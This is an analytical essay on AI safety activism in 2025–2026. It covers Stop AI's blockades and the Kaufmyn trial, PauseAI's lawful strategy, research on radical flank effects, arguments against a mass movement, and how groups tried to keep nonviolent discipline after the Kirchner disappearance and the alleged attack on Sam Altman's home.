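Kaufmyn's lawyer planned to use the necessity defense, which excuses a crime committed to prevent a greater harm. The standard example is a hiker who breaks into an empty cabin to survive a blizzard. In California, the defendant has to prove that she acted in an emergency, had no adequate legal alternative and did not create a greater danger than the one she avoided. She must also have believed the act was necessary, and that belief must have been reasonable.

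Even a juror who feared AI as much as Kaufmyn did could have rejected this defense. The police had offered the protesters a legal alternative a few feet away. Kaufmyn could answer that legal protests had not stopped OpenAI, but by that reasoning anyone whose campaign was failing could claim a right to trespass. The hiker's break-in also saves the hiker, while locking one office door for part of a Saturday does very little to prevent extinction.

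In June 2026 the jury found her guilty of interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to do so, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse, according to Local News Matters' *Jury finds woman guilty in protest that blocked access to OpenAI headquarters* (2026). ynet reports that she hardly disputed her actions and did not persuade the jury that her fear justified them. An acquittal would have helped later protesters less than Stop AI may have hoped, because a jury's verdict does not bind other courts.

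Kaufmyn faced up to a year in jail and expected about 30 days. The judge gave her 14 days, less time served, which Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026) puts at about a week. IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) says she began her term on August 14. She was apparently the first person to serve a jail sentence for protesting against AI, although Guido Reichstadter, one of Stop AI's founders, spent time in the county jail in December 2025 for allegedly violating an order to stay away from OpenAI.

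Her jail sentence attracted far more attention than her trial. About 20 supporters came to the press conference before her first court appearance, and Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet there. When she went to jail, newspapers and websites in Britain and the Middle East covered the story, and the American broadcaster Democracy Now! reported it while introducing its interview with Connor Leahy of ControlAI, *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity*. This partly supports the view that punishment makes people listen. But the jailing of a retired teacher would be news whatever her cause, and Stop AI has not published how many people joined because of her.

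### Why PauseAI obeys the law

According to Morgan, Reichstadter and his cofounder, Sam Kirchner, bonded over civil resistance at PauseAI, which led them to start their own group, Stop AI. But Holly Elmore of PauseAI US, who split with them over breaking the law, told Fortune, "I kicked them out." PauseAI US later said that it had not worked with Stop AI since Stop AI's founding, though Transformer reports that PauseAI US organized a protest with Kirchner in 2024.

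PauseAI's code of conduct requires members to obey the law as well as avoid violence. Elmore calls her group's work "democratic change through democratic means." The rule fits what both organizations ask their volunteers to do, since a congressional aide is more likely to meet with a constituent if he doesn't have to worry that she will blockade the office. Legal protests are also open to people who can't risk arrest, such as immigrants without citizenship and nurses who could lose their licenses.

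PauseAI's choice also follows Bill Moyer's scheme of four roles. Moyer worked on King's housing campaign in Chicago and later with the Clamshell Alliance, whose members felt defeated soon after the Seabrook occupation made nuclear power a national issue. He devised his *Movement Action Plan* partly to show them that they were succeeding. He also warned that each role can go wrong. Citizens can be naive about the institutions they trust, change agents can become absorbed in utopian plans, and reformers can settle for too little. Rebels fail when they act out of anger, treat all authority as the enemy or turn to violence.

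PauseAI casts itself as the change agent in Moyer's scheme, which explains why it doesn't block doors itself but is a much weaker reason to oppose others doing so. Moyer thought rebels were especially important when a movement was first trying to get the public's attention, and AI safety is arguably still at that stage. PauseAI can consistently refuse to be the rebel and keep its distance from a group that plays the part badly, but if it thinks the movement needs no rebels at all, it has adopted only part of Moyer's theory.

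### Thirteen arrests in Washington

The largest group of arrests at an AI company's office in 2026 followed a training that a climate organization helped run. On August 10, the Sunrise Movement, the Young Democratic Socialists of America and a campaign called QuitGPT trained students in Washington. More than 30 of the students then occupied the lobby of OpenAI's lobbying office, according to Common Dreams (2026). *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026) also reports that the occupation lasted two hours. Police arrested 13 people, by Sunrise's count.

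One student said her friends "chose to risk arrest," and more than half of the group was not arrested, so the students seem to have divided the roles much as an affinity group would. But Common Dreams describes the training as a lesson in campus organizing, not in how to behave during an occupation. Sunrise could draw on its own experience from the sit-in at Nancy Pelosi's office.

The students carried signs accusing OpenAI of buying senators, and they spoke about jobs, drinking water and the industry's spending on elections rather than extinction. Sunrise brought a tested method to AI protest but used it for its own grievances. Stop AI did warn about extinction, but it had only a handful of people willing to sit in front of a door.

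### Whether AI safety is ready for more

By late 2026, people in the AI safety movement were arguing about whether it was too cautious. In November, as Anthropic listed its shares on the stock market, protesters gathered to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems. In *The pro-Anthropic protest*, Tadepalli (2026) praised the turnout but complained that the protest was far too friendly. Some signs carried jokes only insiders would understand. One speaker shouted "shut it down!" and then took back the microphone to explain that this meant only self-improvement.

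Tadepalli thinks a reporter would have taken the protest for a family squabble. Many of the protesters knew and liked people at Anthropic. These ties are a problem for a movement that wants to alarm the public, but they could be useful for persuading Anthropic's employees, who might take criticism from a friend more seriously than criticism from a stranger.

Two days after that criticism appeared, Elliot Callender, 22, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters. Davis (2026), in *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening*, reports that Callender demanded that Anthropic stop working on self-improvement, stop developing AI altogether and spend at least 80 percent of its cash and revenue lobbying for a treaty. On Thanksgiving, several supporters joined Callender for a meal without food. The strike reached its tenth day on December 2, when Pho (2026), in *From hunger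 strikes to human barricades*, described a gap between AI safety advocates' urgency and their willingness to take drastic measures.

A hunger strike is legal, but it uses sacrifice much as getting arrested does. In September 2025, Reichstadter fasted in front of Anthropic for 30 days, living on vitamins and electrolytes, and stopped without any reply from its chief executive. During the strike, a skeptic in the forum discussion *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy* argued that a strike must either coerce its target or win public attention. The skeptic said this one could not coerce Anthropic and would reach only people who already agreed. The skeptic was right about coercion but too pessimistic about reach, since Business Insider and The Verge both covered the strike.

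Some advocates may be afraid of jail, or of what their colleagues would think. But the gap that Pho describes need not come from cowardice or hypocrisy, because someone can believe that AI will probably kill her and still think that getting arrested would make no difference or make things worse. The dispute then depends on how disruptive protest affects other people's opinions, which researchers have studied.

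### What radical groups do for moderate ones

The radical flank effect is the way a movement's radical wing raises or lowers support for its moderate wing. The sociologist Herbert Haines developed the idea in the 1980s from the history of civil rights. He found that outside donations to moderate Black organizations grew during the 1960s as more radical ones became prominent, apparently because donors wanted to strengthen the moderates.

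*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), by Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg, reports two online experiments with 2,772 participants in total. Participants read about a moderate group in the animal rights or climate movement. The researchers kept the description of that group the same and varied the description of the movement's other wing. Participants supported the moderates more when the other wing used radical tactics, because the moderates seemed less radical by comparison. Radical demands alone did not have this effect.

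The experiments provide good evidence of cause and effect because participants were randomly assigned what to read. But the radical tactics they read about included property destruction and violence, which are much more extreme than Stop AI's use of a chain and padlock. Participants also gave their opinions minutes after reading a short text, without having their commutes disrupted or hearing opponents claim that the two groups were really the same.

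For *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (2024), Markus Ostarek, Simpson and two colleagues surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after a real campaign, in which Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, London's orbital motorway, in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil were also more likely to have increased their support for Friends of the Earth.

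This is weaker evidence of cause, because nobody could assign people to hear about the protests. A United Nations climate summit was taking place in Egypt at the same time, so people who followed the news that week would have learned about both. The survey found no comparable rise in support for climate policies, which was both groups' ultimate goal.

In another 2024 paper, Johannes Brehm and Henri Gruhl used a better method to separate the effect of protests from other influences on opinion. From a German survey of 24,535 people, they compared those who happened to answer just before a climate protest with those who answered just after one. Concern about climate change was on average 1.2 percentage points higher afterwards. It rose most when concern in the preceding weeks had been low, and no group became significantly less concerned. The protests included both school strikes and civil disobedience.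 This is mildly encouraging for AI protesters, though being concerned about AI falls well short of supporting a pause in its development.

Radical tactics can also hurt the movement that uses them. In six experiments for *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found that people supported a movement less when its protests were more extreme. This is consistent with the 2022 result, because a blockade can make Stop AI less popular and PauseAI more popular at the same time.

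### Why the British groups stepped back

The two groups that inspired Stop AI have both given up the tactic it took from them. On 31 December 2022, Extinction Rebellion's British branch announced it would shift away from public disruption as its main tactic. Emissions were still rising, and the group wanted far more people to take part while new laws were making protest riskier. It promised to "prioritise attendance over arrest and relationships over roadblocks." In April 2023, tens of thousands of people joined its four-day legal demonstration around Parliament. The government ignored their demands, so legal protest did not bring quick results either.

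Just Stop Oil announced in March 2025 that it would end its disruptive protests, and said it had won. The Labour government elected the previous July had promised to issue no new licenses for oil and gas exploration, which was the group's original demand, but Labour would probably have made that promise anyway. The risk of prison may also have influenced the group's decision, though few groups would want to say so. In July 2024 a judge sentenced five activists to four or five years for planning to block the M25, partly on the evidence of a Zoom call. An appeal court later shortened the terms.

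The prosecutions have continued since the campaign ended. In September 2026, an Oxford court gave suspended sentences to two young men who had sprayed a university library building orange in October 2023. According to Just Stop Oil (2026), the judge ruled out a defense based on proportionality before the trial and suggested he could keep them out of prison if they pleaded guilty. Kaufmyn's week in jail seems light by comparison, but American courts could also become harsher if blockades of AI companies became common.

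### When few people know the moderates

Friends of the Earth had campaigned in Britain for half a century before Just Stop Oil blocked the M25, so people who disliked the blockades had a familiar alternative. AI safety advocates are much less well known, and Waging Nonviolence pointed out in 2025 that they had no equivalent of Martin Luther King Jr. or Greta Thunberg. People angered by Stop AI may not know that they could support PauseAI instead.

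Suppose a blockade raises support for PauseAI, as the moderate group, by 2.6 points among people who have heard of it, as the British survey might suggest. If one person in ten has heard of it (an invented figure), support in the whole population rises by about a quarter of a point, which is too small a change for a survey of 1,415 people to detect.

The experiments are more encouraging. Simpson and his colleagues described the moderate group to participants during the experiment, and the effect still appeared. A newspaper could do the same by quoting PauseAI in its report on a blockade. PauseAI would need a spokesperson ready that morning, and readers would need to remember which group was which. The similar names, PauseAI and Stop AI, make that difficult. Fortune introduced both groups in an April 2026 article, but only because a man who had posted in both groups' online forums was accused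 of firebombing Altman's house. Both groups said in the article that he was not a member.

The effect could also work on people who already know the field. Haines's evidence concerned donors, and a foundation officer or congressional aide can tell the AI groups apart even if the public can't. An aide who has read about protesters chaining doors may welcome a PauseAI US volunteer who brings a polite letter. Nobody seems to have tested this. PauseAI was short of money in 2026, so there is little sign that Stop AI's blockades had brought it donors.

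The best-known alternative to Stop AI among the wider public may be Anthropic, an AI company whose chief executive has also called for slower development. People who have heard of Anthropic and Stop AI but not of PauseAI may see Anthropic as the reasonable middle. The contrast would then benefit a company that Stop AI wants to close.

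## The case against building a mass movement on AI risk

Groups that coach volunteers, found chapters, call walkouts and block doors assume that public pressure could slow AI down. Skeptics, many of whom also worry about extinction, think a mass movement would achieve little or make things worse. Anton Leicht made the fullest case against one in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, published in September 2025. He advised funders to avoid movement-building and advised credible policy organizations not to try to take advantage of any surge in protest.

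### Whether officials need public pressure

Perhaps a few dozen people, who run the leading companies or hold senior posts in Washington and Beijing, decide how fast AI advances. An adviser whom one of them trusts may therefore achieve far more than a PauseAI chapter, and much faster. A commenter from CeSIA, a French AI safety center, made this objection under da Rui and Fournes's post, citing the "Fable ban," in which the US government restricted a leading AI model although no visible constituency had asked for it.

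According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an order on June 12, 2026, barring foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most powerful models, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. To comply, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. The government feared that hostile users could "jailbreak" Fable, meaning get around its safeguards. Anthropic answered that the technique found only minor software flaws, which other public models could find too. A senior official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* blamed Anthropic's response to the problem.

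In one evening, a government order took a leading model away from its users, which no AI safety group has come close to doing. But the Commerce Department lifted the order on June 30, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on protocols and report malicious activity (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026). Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, judged that the industry was back where it had been before. The order had also restricted only who could use the two models, so Anthropic remained free to train a stronger one.

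PauseAI conceded in its reply that governments sometimes act without public pressure. But it argued that a lasting international pause would hurt a powerful industry and frustrate governments that want to lead in AI, so even sympathetic officials won't pursue one without public pressure to counter that opposition. It added that a successor can reverse an executive's overnight decision just as quickly. President Biden's order on AI had already been reversed this way.

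President Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons in November 1969 supports the skeptics better than Fable does. It followed lobbying by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who knew Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger. No mass movement had demanded it, yet a treaty followed in 1972 and no later president has reversed the decision. Da Rui and Fournes also mention the moratorium on human cloning as a case that needed no strong constituency. But Nixon's advisers saw little military use for biological weapons, and there was no human cloning industry. AI companies have customers and investors who would press from the start for any restrictions to be reversed.

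The economist Mancur Olson explained this kind of imbalance in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). A few firms with billions at stake will each pay for lobbyists, while each member of a large public is tempted to leave the work to someone else. Extinction is unusual in that everyone's stake is as large as it could be, but the temptation remains because one person's letter changes the odds so little. PauseAI makes the same argument when it says that diffuse interests, unlike concentrated ones, need organizers.

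Leicht acknowledges that public opinion can matter. In July 2025, 99 senators voted to strike down a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, which he attributes to genuine popular opposition voiced by Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn. He thinks this shows that the opposition already existed and nobody had to build it. That December, President Trump targeted state AI laws by executive order instead, so popular opposition seems to have had more effect on Congress than on the White House.

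Ratifying a treaty takes two-thirds of the Senate. An adviser close to the president could get negotiations started but couldn't deliver 67 votes, and organized voters in thirty or forty states might help win them. A president could sign a weaker agreement without the Senate, but the next president could drop it.

### Who would end up using the public's support

A movement might also win public support and then lose control of it. TsviBT relayed this argument from a group chat in a comment on the LessWrong post *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, though TsviBT favors campaigning for a halt. The argument is that movement-builders create a "big blob" of political will but aren't very good at politics, so more skilled actors soon take it over. They might write rules that entrench the leading companies, or that hold back American developers and leave China alone in the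 lead.

The chat's example was the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress created in 1887 to protect farmers and merchants from unfair railroad prices. In 1892 Richard Olney, a railroad lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek its abolition. He wrote that the commission "satisfies the popular clamor for a government supervision of railroads" while supervising them in little more than name. The example is less clear-cut than the chat suggests, because historians disagree about whether regulation helped the railroads. Gabriel Kolko argued that the railroads had wanted federal regulation because it limited competition among them. Albro Martin thought the commission had damaged them before the First World War by refusing to let them raise prices.

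Something similar could happen in AI without a conspiracy. When the Fable dispute ended, Anthropic said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common way to score jailbreaks and respond to them. Bove reports that Anthropic hoped this would become the basis of industry-wide rules. A start-up might then have to meet a standard that some of the world's largest companies had written with their own staff and budgets in mind.

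But no mass movement helped create that arrangement. Companies try to shape rules whenever governments write them, no matter who asked for them. One commenter made the same point about the railroads, and added that a skeptic would have to show that captured rules are worse than an unregulated race. TsviBT answered that private negotiation has some natural protection that a public campaign lacks. That may be true for outsiders, but the industry's lobbyists are also most effective in private.

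PauseAI's main defense is a precise demand. A politician could satisfy a call to "regulate AI" with a rule about labeling chatbots, but a pause would have to stop the training of larger models. Even so, a pause might suit the leading companies. They could keep selling their current models, save the money they now spend developing the next ones, and stop worrying that a rival will overtake them. Someone who cares only about extinction may find this acceptable, but the same companies would strongly influence when the pause ended.

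Leicht thinks precise demands also have a drawback, because useful policies change with the technology and members of a mass movement can feel betrayed when its demands change. If a movement had formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, a model from 2023, its demand would be unworkable today. Stop AI's early proposal for a fixed limit on computing power had the same problem from the start. A demand to "freeze" AI stays relevant longer than a numerical limit because it applies to whatever exists when the freeze begins, but somebody still has to turn it into numbers for a treaty.

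He also points out that members can't see whether they are winning, because nobody can count extinctions avoided. Road safety campaigners can count deaths and use the count to decide when to move from seat belts to car design or speed limits. A company that stops releasing its best models and uses them only internally may look as if it has given in, although the danger could be growing.

### Why better-known groups attract more support

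In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. More than 100,000 people signed, among them Bannon and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. PauseAI had been asking for something similar for two years and had attracted far less support. The CeSIA commenter concluded that PauseAI has a poor reputation and that people who want AI to slow down don't want to be associated with it.

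PauseAI blamed its limited reach. FLI spent $17 million in 2024, at least 85 times PauseAI's average of less than $200,000 a year. But money doesn't explain everything, because by PauseAI's own account, Bengio deliberately keeps some distance from its advocacy to protect a position in the middle. He did sign FLI's statement, so he is willing to join some groups in making a public demand. A survey could separate the effects of reputation and reach by showing people the same demand under different groups' names.

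ControlAI offers another alternative. In mid-2025 Ben and Severin, two organizers who had been looking for outreach groups to join, reported that ControlAI had spoken to 70 British MPs and Lords, and that 31 of them had agreed to oppose superintelligence publicly. That is a high success rate for cold emails. PauseAI's British chapter got 60 politicians to sign its letter to Google DeepMind, but that letter accused one company of breaking a promise, which is easier to endorse than opposition to superintelligence.

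ControlAI has found a cheap way to reach the public. The videos on its own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer reports, while one video it paid a popular creator to make drew 1.6 million. Most of those viewers did nothing more, and PauseAI calls this work shallow because it doesn't produce people who go on to persuade their friends. Ben and Severin similarly found ControlAI's plan the most convincing of any group's but thought PauseAI better able to take in volunteers. Someone who wants a signature should probably go to FLI or ControlAI, but neither would have much use for a volunteer with three free evenings a week.

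Leicht worries more that protesters will damage everyone else's reputation. He accepts that radicals can make moderates look reasonable, but only if the public can tell them apart, which he doubts. A critic in *What are some criticisms of PauseAI?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, unintentionally supports that doubt. The critic accuses PauseAI of imitating climate protest without understanding it, and gives the example of blockading an AI company's office. Blockades are Stop AI's tactic, not PauseAI's, and if a reader of a specialist forum can confuse the two groups, a senator's aide can too.

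Leicht also fears that organizing will make real public concern look fake. Politicians care about 5,000 protesters mainly because they assume many other voters feel the same way. If a newspaper finds that a technology donor paid for the organizers, an official can dismiss the protesters, and then perhaps everyone who agrees with them. Leicht says Trump administration officials were already watching where AI safety groups got their money. PauseAI's small budget makes it an unlikely target for this charge, but it has taken money from FLI. Chapters funded by their own members' fees, as the French one increasingly is, can best rebut the charge.

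### Chapters far from where companies build AI

Most of PauseAI's chapters are in countries that don't build the most advanced AI. The federation has none in the United States or China. One commenter thought PauseAI's strategy was close to the best available but chose not to donate, mainly because of where its chapters are. The commenter guessed that a treaty is three times as likely to go through if it originates with American rather than Australian policymakers, but admitted having no evidence for that number.

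The objection applies more to donors than to volunteers, because a donor in Sydney can fund a group in Washington, while an Australian teacher has no US senator to write to. It also applies to one federation rather than the whole movement, since PauseAI US, Humans in Control and Irreplaceable all organize Americans.

PauseAI wants to build chapters in Asia, but the Chinese government doesn't tolerate independent protest movements, so the kind of constituency PauseAI wants in Europe couldn't form openly in China. Da Rui and Fournes point to a 2025 Chinese safety framework that lists loss of control among the risks, and to leading Chinese scientists who have signed warnings about catastrophe. These are reasons to think China might negotiate, but they don't show that campaigners could push it to do so.

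Australian volunteers reply that allied governments can press both the United States and China. Australia has good relations with the United States and trades heavily with China. One volunteer suggested that Indonesia, Vietnam and Singapore could join such an effort, because neither power would have to see accepting a proposal from non-aligned countries as surrendering to the other.

The treaty banning land mines is both an encouraging precedent and a warning. Campaigners and mid-sized governments, led by Canada, got 122 countries to sign it in December 1997, only fourteen months after Canada proposed it. The United States, China and Russia never joined. Each country that gave up mines made some people safer, but an AI pause without the United States and China would leave out most of the companies it is meant to stop.

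A few smaller countries have leverage beyond persuasion. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Dutch government has already kept those machines from China at America's request. Dutch voters could therefore have influence far out of proportion to their number. The Fable order also showed allied governments how much they depend on Washington. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch," according to Sobhan, but they concluded that Europe needed more control over its own AI, which could add another competitor to the race.

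### What else the money and people could do

Even a useful movement might displace better work. Da Rui and Fournes list "crowding out" among the ways PauseAI could do harm, and admit that it is hard to observe. They propose to watch whether PauseAI's donations come from donors who also fund other valuable work, and say they would shrink or merge the organization if a better project were short of resources.

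PauseAI is asking for little by the field's standards. It needs about $300,000 a year to survive and about $1 million a year to grow as planned. FLI spent enough in 2024 to cover the larger budget for 17 years. Fournes is more than 80 percent confident that ten times the resources would let PauseAI build a large, effective movement within two years. He gives no comparable figure for how much that movement would reduce the risk, which a donor would need to compare PauseAI with safety research.

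The field might lose more from the people a mass movement recruits than from the money it spends. The software developer who quit his job to volunteer full time said he could not have worked in AI safety otherwise, so the field lost nothing when PauseAI recruited him. But the group also wants a policy director and senior public affairs staff. People who can do those jobs well are scarce, and ControlAI or a congressional office might make better use of them.

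Leicht would rather back narrow groups that each represent a particular constituency. His model is Encode, an organization of high school and college students that has campaigned against deepfakes and co-sponsored SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. A narrow group is harder to take over, and opponents can't easily blame it for a blockade by people outside it. But such groups campaign on extinction only when it fits their own cause. An artists' association, for example, has good reasons to fight over copyright but little reason to push for a treaty on superintelligence.

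The CeSIA commenter, though critical of PauseAI elsewhere, gave it credit on this point. The commenter thought some public movement on AI was coming anyway, and that people worried about jobs or copyright would lead it if PauseAI didn't. Irreplaceable's coalition of unions and climate groups, which formed soon afterwards, suggests this was right. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* recommends meeting such people in unions, churches and town halls. Leicht could answer that a movement which is coming anyway doesn't need AI safety's money, and that the field should avoid taking the blame for it. His advice would have been easier to follow in 2025, when the field might still have prevented a public movement on AI by staying out.

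At these prices, a donor who expects a mass movement to form anyway has good reason to fund some people in it who understand extinction risk. A policy specialist choosing between jobs has less reason to work in the movement.

### How AI differs from segregation and climate change

Methods from older campaigns might also fail because AI is a different kind of problem.

| | Segregation | Climate change | Extinction risk from AI |
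|---|---|---|---|
| Who suffers now | Black Southerners, every day | People hit by floods, fires and heat | Nobody yet, though AI does other harm |
| What a photograph can show | Police dogs attacking marchers | Burning forests, flooded streets | Offices and data centers |
| What supporters can withhold | Bus fares, shopping, obedience | Investment, some purchases | Subscriptions, skilled labor, building permits |

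Movements are usually started by people who have already been harmed, and organizers lack such people when nobody has suffered yet. A *Social Change Lab* trial in March 2026 had 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI and then measured their willingness to act. Extinction scored lowest, at 14 out of 100, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. Da Rui and Fournes admit that many people may see the cause as one pursued for future generations, but they expect the movement to grow faster once people realize that their own lives are at risk.

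But people have also campaigned for strangers. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, told Transformer that British abolitionism gives him hope because it quickly changed the public's mind about something deeply embedded in the economy. Few of its supporters had been slaves. One campaigner estimated that 300,000 Britons gave up slave-grown sugar around 1791. They could read the autobiography of Olaudah Equiano, a former slave, and see a diagram of how traders packed people into a ship. The closest equivalent for AI groups is testimony from researchers who resign and describe what their companies are building. Organizers should probably have one of these researchers speak to an audience before they hand out leaflets about probabilities.

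AI risk is hard to show, which is a problem for mass protest in particular. A rally outside OpenAI doesn't produce pictures of the harm it is protesting, as the Birmingham campaign did. Groups that wait for a trigger event are therefore relying on an accident to provide those pictures. Waging Nonviolence adds that most people enjoy using AI, whereas no one enjoyed being refused service at a lunch counter.

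Climate campaigners could answer doubters by pointing to a scientific consensus. The critic in the forum discussion thinks AI safety has none, and compares its protests to an Extinction Rebellion blockade in the mid-19th century. That comparison is much weaker now that the heads of the leading AI companies warn of the danger. They still disagree about how likely it is, so a volunteer can tell people that experts are worried but can't cite a probability that experts agree on. Even with a consensus, climate campaigners have had limited success. *The current AI strategic landscape*, by someone who has spent a lifetime on such campaigns, calls the contest of the public and experts against corporations and governments "AT BEST slow going."

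Civil rights and climate campaigns can keep their members going with partial victories. When six Nashville stores opened their lunch counters, the students had won something real even though the rest of the South stayed segregated, and any cut in carbon dioxide helps. A pause on AI development may be worth very little if one capable developer ignores it, so AI groups can't rely on small versions of the final victory. They need intermediate goals, such as a legislator's public pledge, and have to explain why those matter.

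AI safety groups differ most from earlier campaigns in what their supporters can withhold. In Montgomery, Alabama, Black passengers made up about three-quarters of the bus company's riders, and they stayed off the buses for 381 days from December 1955. AI companies sell much of their output to other businesses, so the few thousand people in PauseAI could all cancel their subscriptions without noticeably reducing revenue. Investors could do more damage, but most of them invested because they expect AI to advance.

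Employees and towns can withhold more from AI companies than the general public can. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyze military drone footage, and some resigned. Google let the contract lapse. A county board can refuse to let a company build a data center. AI safety groups have mostly borrowed marches, chapters and letters to politicians, which suit a large voting public. Withholding cooperation, as the Montgomery bus boycotters did, would suit a few hundred researchers better, because a company would struggle to replace them. If AI takes over more of their work, a walkout will disrupt the company less each year.

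## Whether loosely connected groups can stay nonviolent

Anton Leicht worries that protesters will damage the reputation of others in AI safety. His concern would matter most if a protester hurt somebody. Nonviolent discipline means staying nonviolent, even when provoked. James Lawson could watch his students practice it every week in one basement, but an AI safety group may know a supporter only by a username.

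The methods that help a movement grow fastest also give it the least control over who acts in its name. Organizers get to know the volunteers they coach, but they may never meet most members of self-directed chapters or the strangers who join during a surge of interest. Groups that break the law need the most discipline, because they put people in front of police officers and angry employees. Two recent cases tested how much control AI safety groups have, one involving a founder and the other a man whom organizers had met only online.

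### Sam Kirchner's disappearance

In late October 2025, Stop AI elected a new leader, who wanted a more hopeful message than co-founder Sam Kirchner did. About three weeks later, according to a Stop AI statement reproduced by Techdirt, Kirchner assaulted a member who refused to give him access to the group's money. He also made statements renouncing nonviolence, and the member feared he might get a weapon and use it against employees of AI companies. Stop AI kept him from the money, told the police and expelled him. When his colleagues met him later that day, he accepted responsibility and agreed to say so publicly.

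On the morning of November 21, they found his home in West Oakland unlocked and empty. They warned the major AI companies, and OpenAI told employees at its San Francisco headquarters to shelter in place.

It is unclear how specific the threat was. People who called the police said Kirchner had threatened to go to several OpenAI offices and "murder people," while Stop AI said it knew of no specific threat. No attack followed. A judge issued a warrant for his arrest only because he had missed a hearing that day over Stop AI's blockades. He was still missing in mid-April 2026, Fortune reported, so no court had tested the allegations of assault or threats.

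### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Five months later, at about 3:37 a.m. on April 10, 2026, Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, allegedly threw a lit Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's property in San Francisco, according to the FBI's sworn account in *Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026). The device set fire to the top of a driveway gate and injured nobody. At about 5 a.m. he allegedly struck the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and told guards he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside.

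Police arrested him there and found kerosene, a lighter and a document listing the names and addresses of AI executives and investors. One part was about "our impending extinction." In another, the writer said that if he was going to advocate killing, he "must lead by example."

San Francisco's district attorney charged Moreno-Gama with trying to murder Altman and a security guard, according to ABC News' *Man charged with attempted murder after allegedly throwing Molotov cocktail* (2026). He pleaded not guilty in state court and also faces federal explosives and firearms charges. His public defender called the case "a property crime at best," according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026), and later said Moreno-Gama had been suffering from acute psychosis. A prosecutor complained that the defense had blacked out most of a doctor's report,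 Courthouse News reported.

Police also considered whether Moreno-Gama had help. They searched for a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout (Maxwell, 2026, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*), but the call is weak evidence of a conspiracy. As of the latest court report, ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (July 8, 2026), a judge had set August 19 for a preliminary hearing on whether there was enough evidence for a trial. Moreno-Gama had a diagnosis that could qualify him for treatment instead of prosecution, but his lawyer said the defense was not seeking that for now.

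The suspect's documented links to AI safety groups are slight. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says he joined its public Discord server about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US said he had gone no further in onboarding and had never held an official role. PauseAI told Fortune that none of his messages explicitly called for violence. In December 2025 he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could ‘Lead to Human Extinction’* reports that he used the alias "Butlerian Jihadist," a reference to the war on thinking machines in the *Dune* novels.

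Several months before the attack, Moreno-Gama also joined Stop AI's public forum, introduced himself and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" Someone told him firmly that it would, and by Stop AI's account he never posted there again. In its statement, the FBI does not accuse either group of helping him.

### What the safeguards can reach

The civil rights campaigns had the strictest safeguards. In Birmingham in 1963, volunteers signed a commitment card with ten promises, including to refrain from violence "of fist, tongue, or heart" and to obey the captain of their demonstration. They also gave an address and a next of kin, and Martin Luther King Jr.'s staff asked them to hand over any knives. Organizers therefore knew who the volunteers were before a march and had some idea how they might behave.

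But the card bound only the people who signed it. That May, bystanders began throwing rocks and bottles at the Birmingham police, and James Bevel, one of the organizers, borrowed a police bullhorn to tell them to leave if they would not be nonviolent.

Marshals can control people who simply turn up. On March 28, 1968, King led a march in Memphis for striking sanitation workers. His own staff had not prepared it. Some young people smashed shop windows, a police officer shot and killed 16-year-old Larry Payne, and aides hurried King away. Eleven days later, after King's murder, tens of thousands of people marched silently through the city with marshals beside them. Grief and the National Guard also helped keep that march calm.

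Before an action, Extinction Rebellion asks people to accept a short agreement to respect everyone, including the police, to use no physical or verbal violence, and to bring no weapons, alcohol or drugs. The agreement, along with practice at calming angry people, suits planned protests with many newcomers, but it works less well under pressure. At Canning Town, one of the activists on the train roof kicked at the angry commuters below.

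AI groups rely more on online moderation and written rules, such as PauseAI's code of conduct. Da Rui and Fournes also say that PauseAI will not ally with anyone it expects to "foster violence." Only some of these measures could have reached Moreno-Gama before the attack:

| Safeguard | Who used it | Could it reach someone known only online? |
|---|---|---|
| Signed pledge and screening | Birmingham campaign | Only if he volunteered for a protest |
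| Marshals | Civil rights marches | No |
| Action agreement and de-escalation practice | Extinction Rebellion | Only if he came to a training or protest |
| Code of conduct | PauseAI | Yes, while he used its server |
| Moderation | PauseAI, Stop AI | Yes |
| Refusing alliances, revoking a chapter's license | PauseAI | No |
| Public dissociation | PauseAI, Stop AI | Rarely, since it usually follows the violence |

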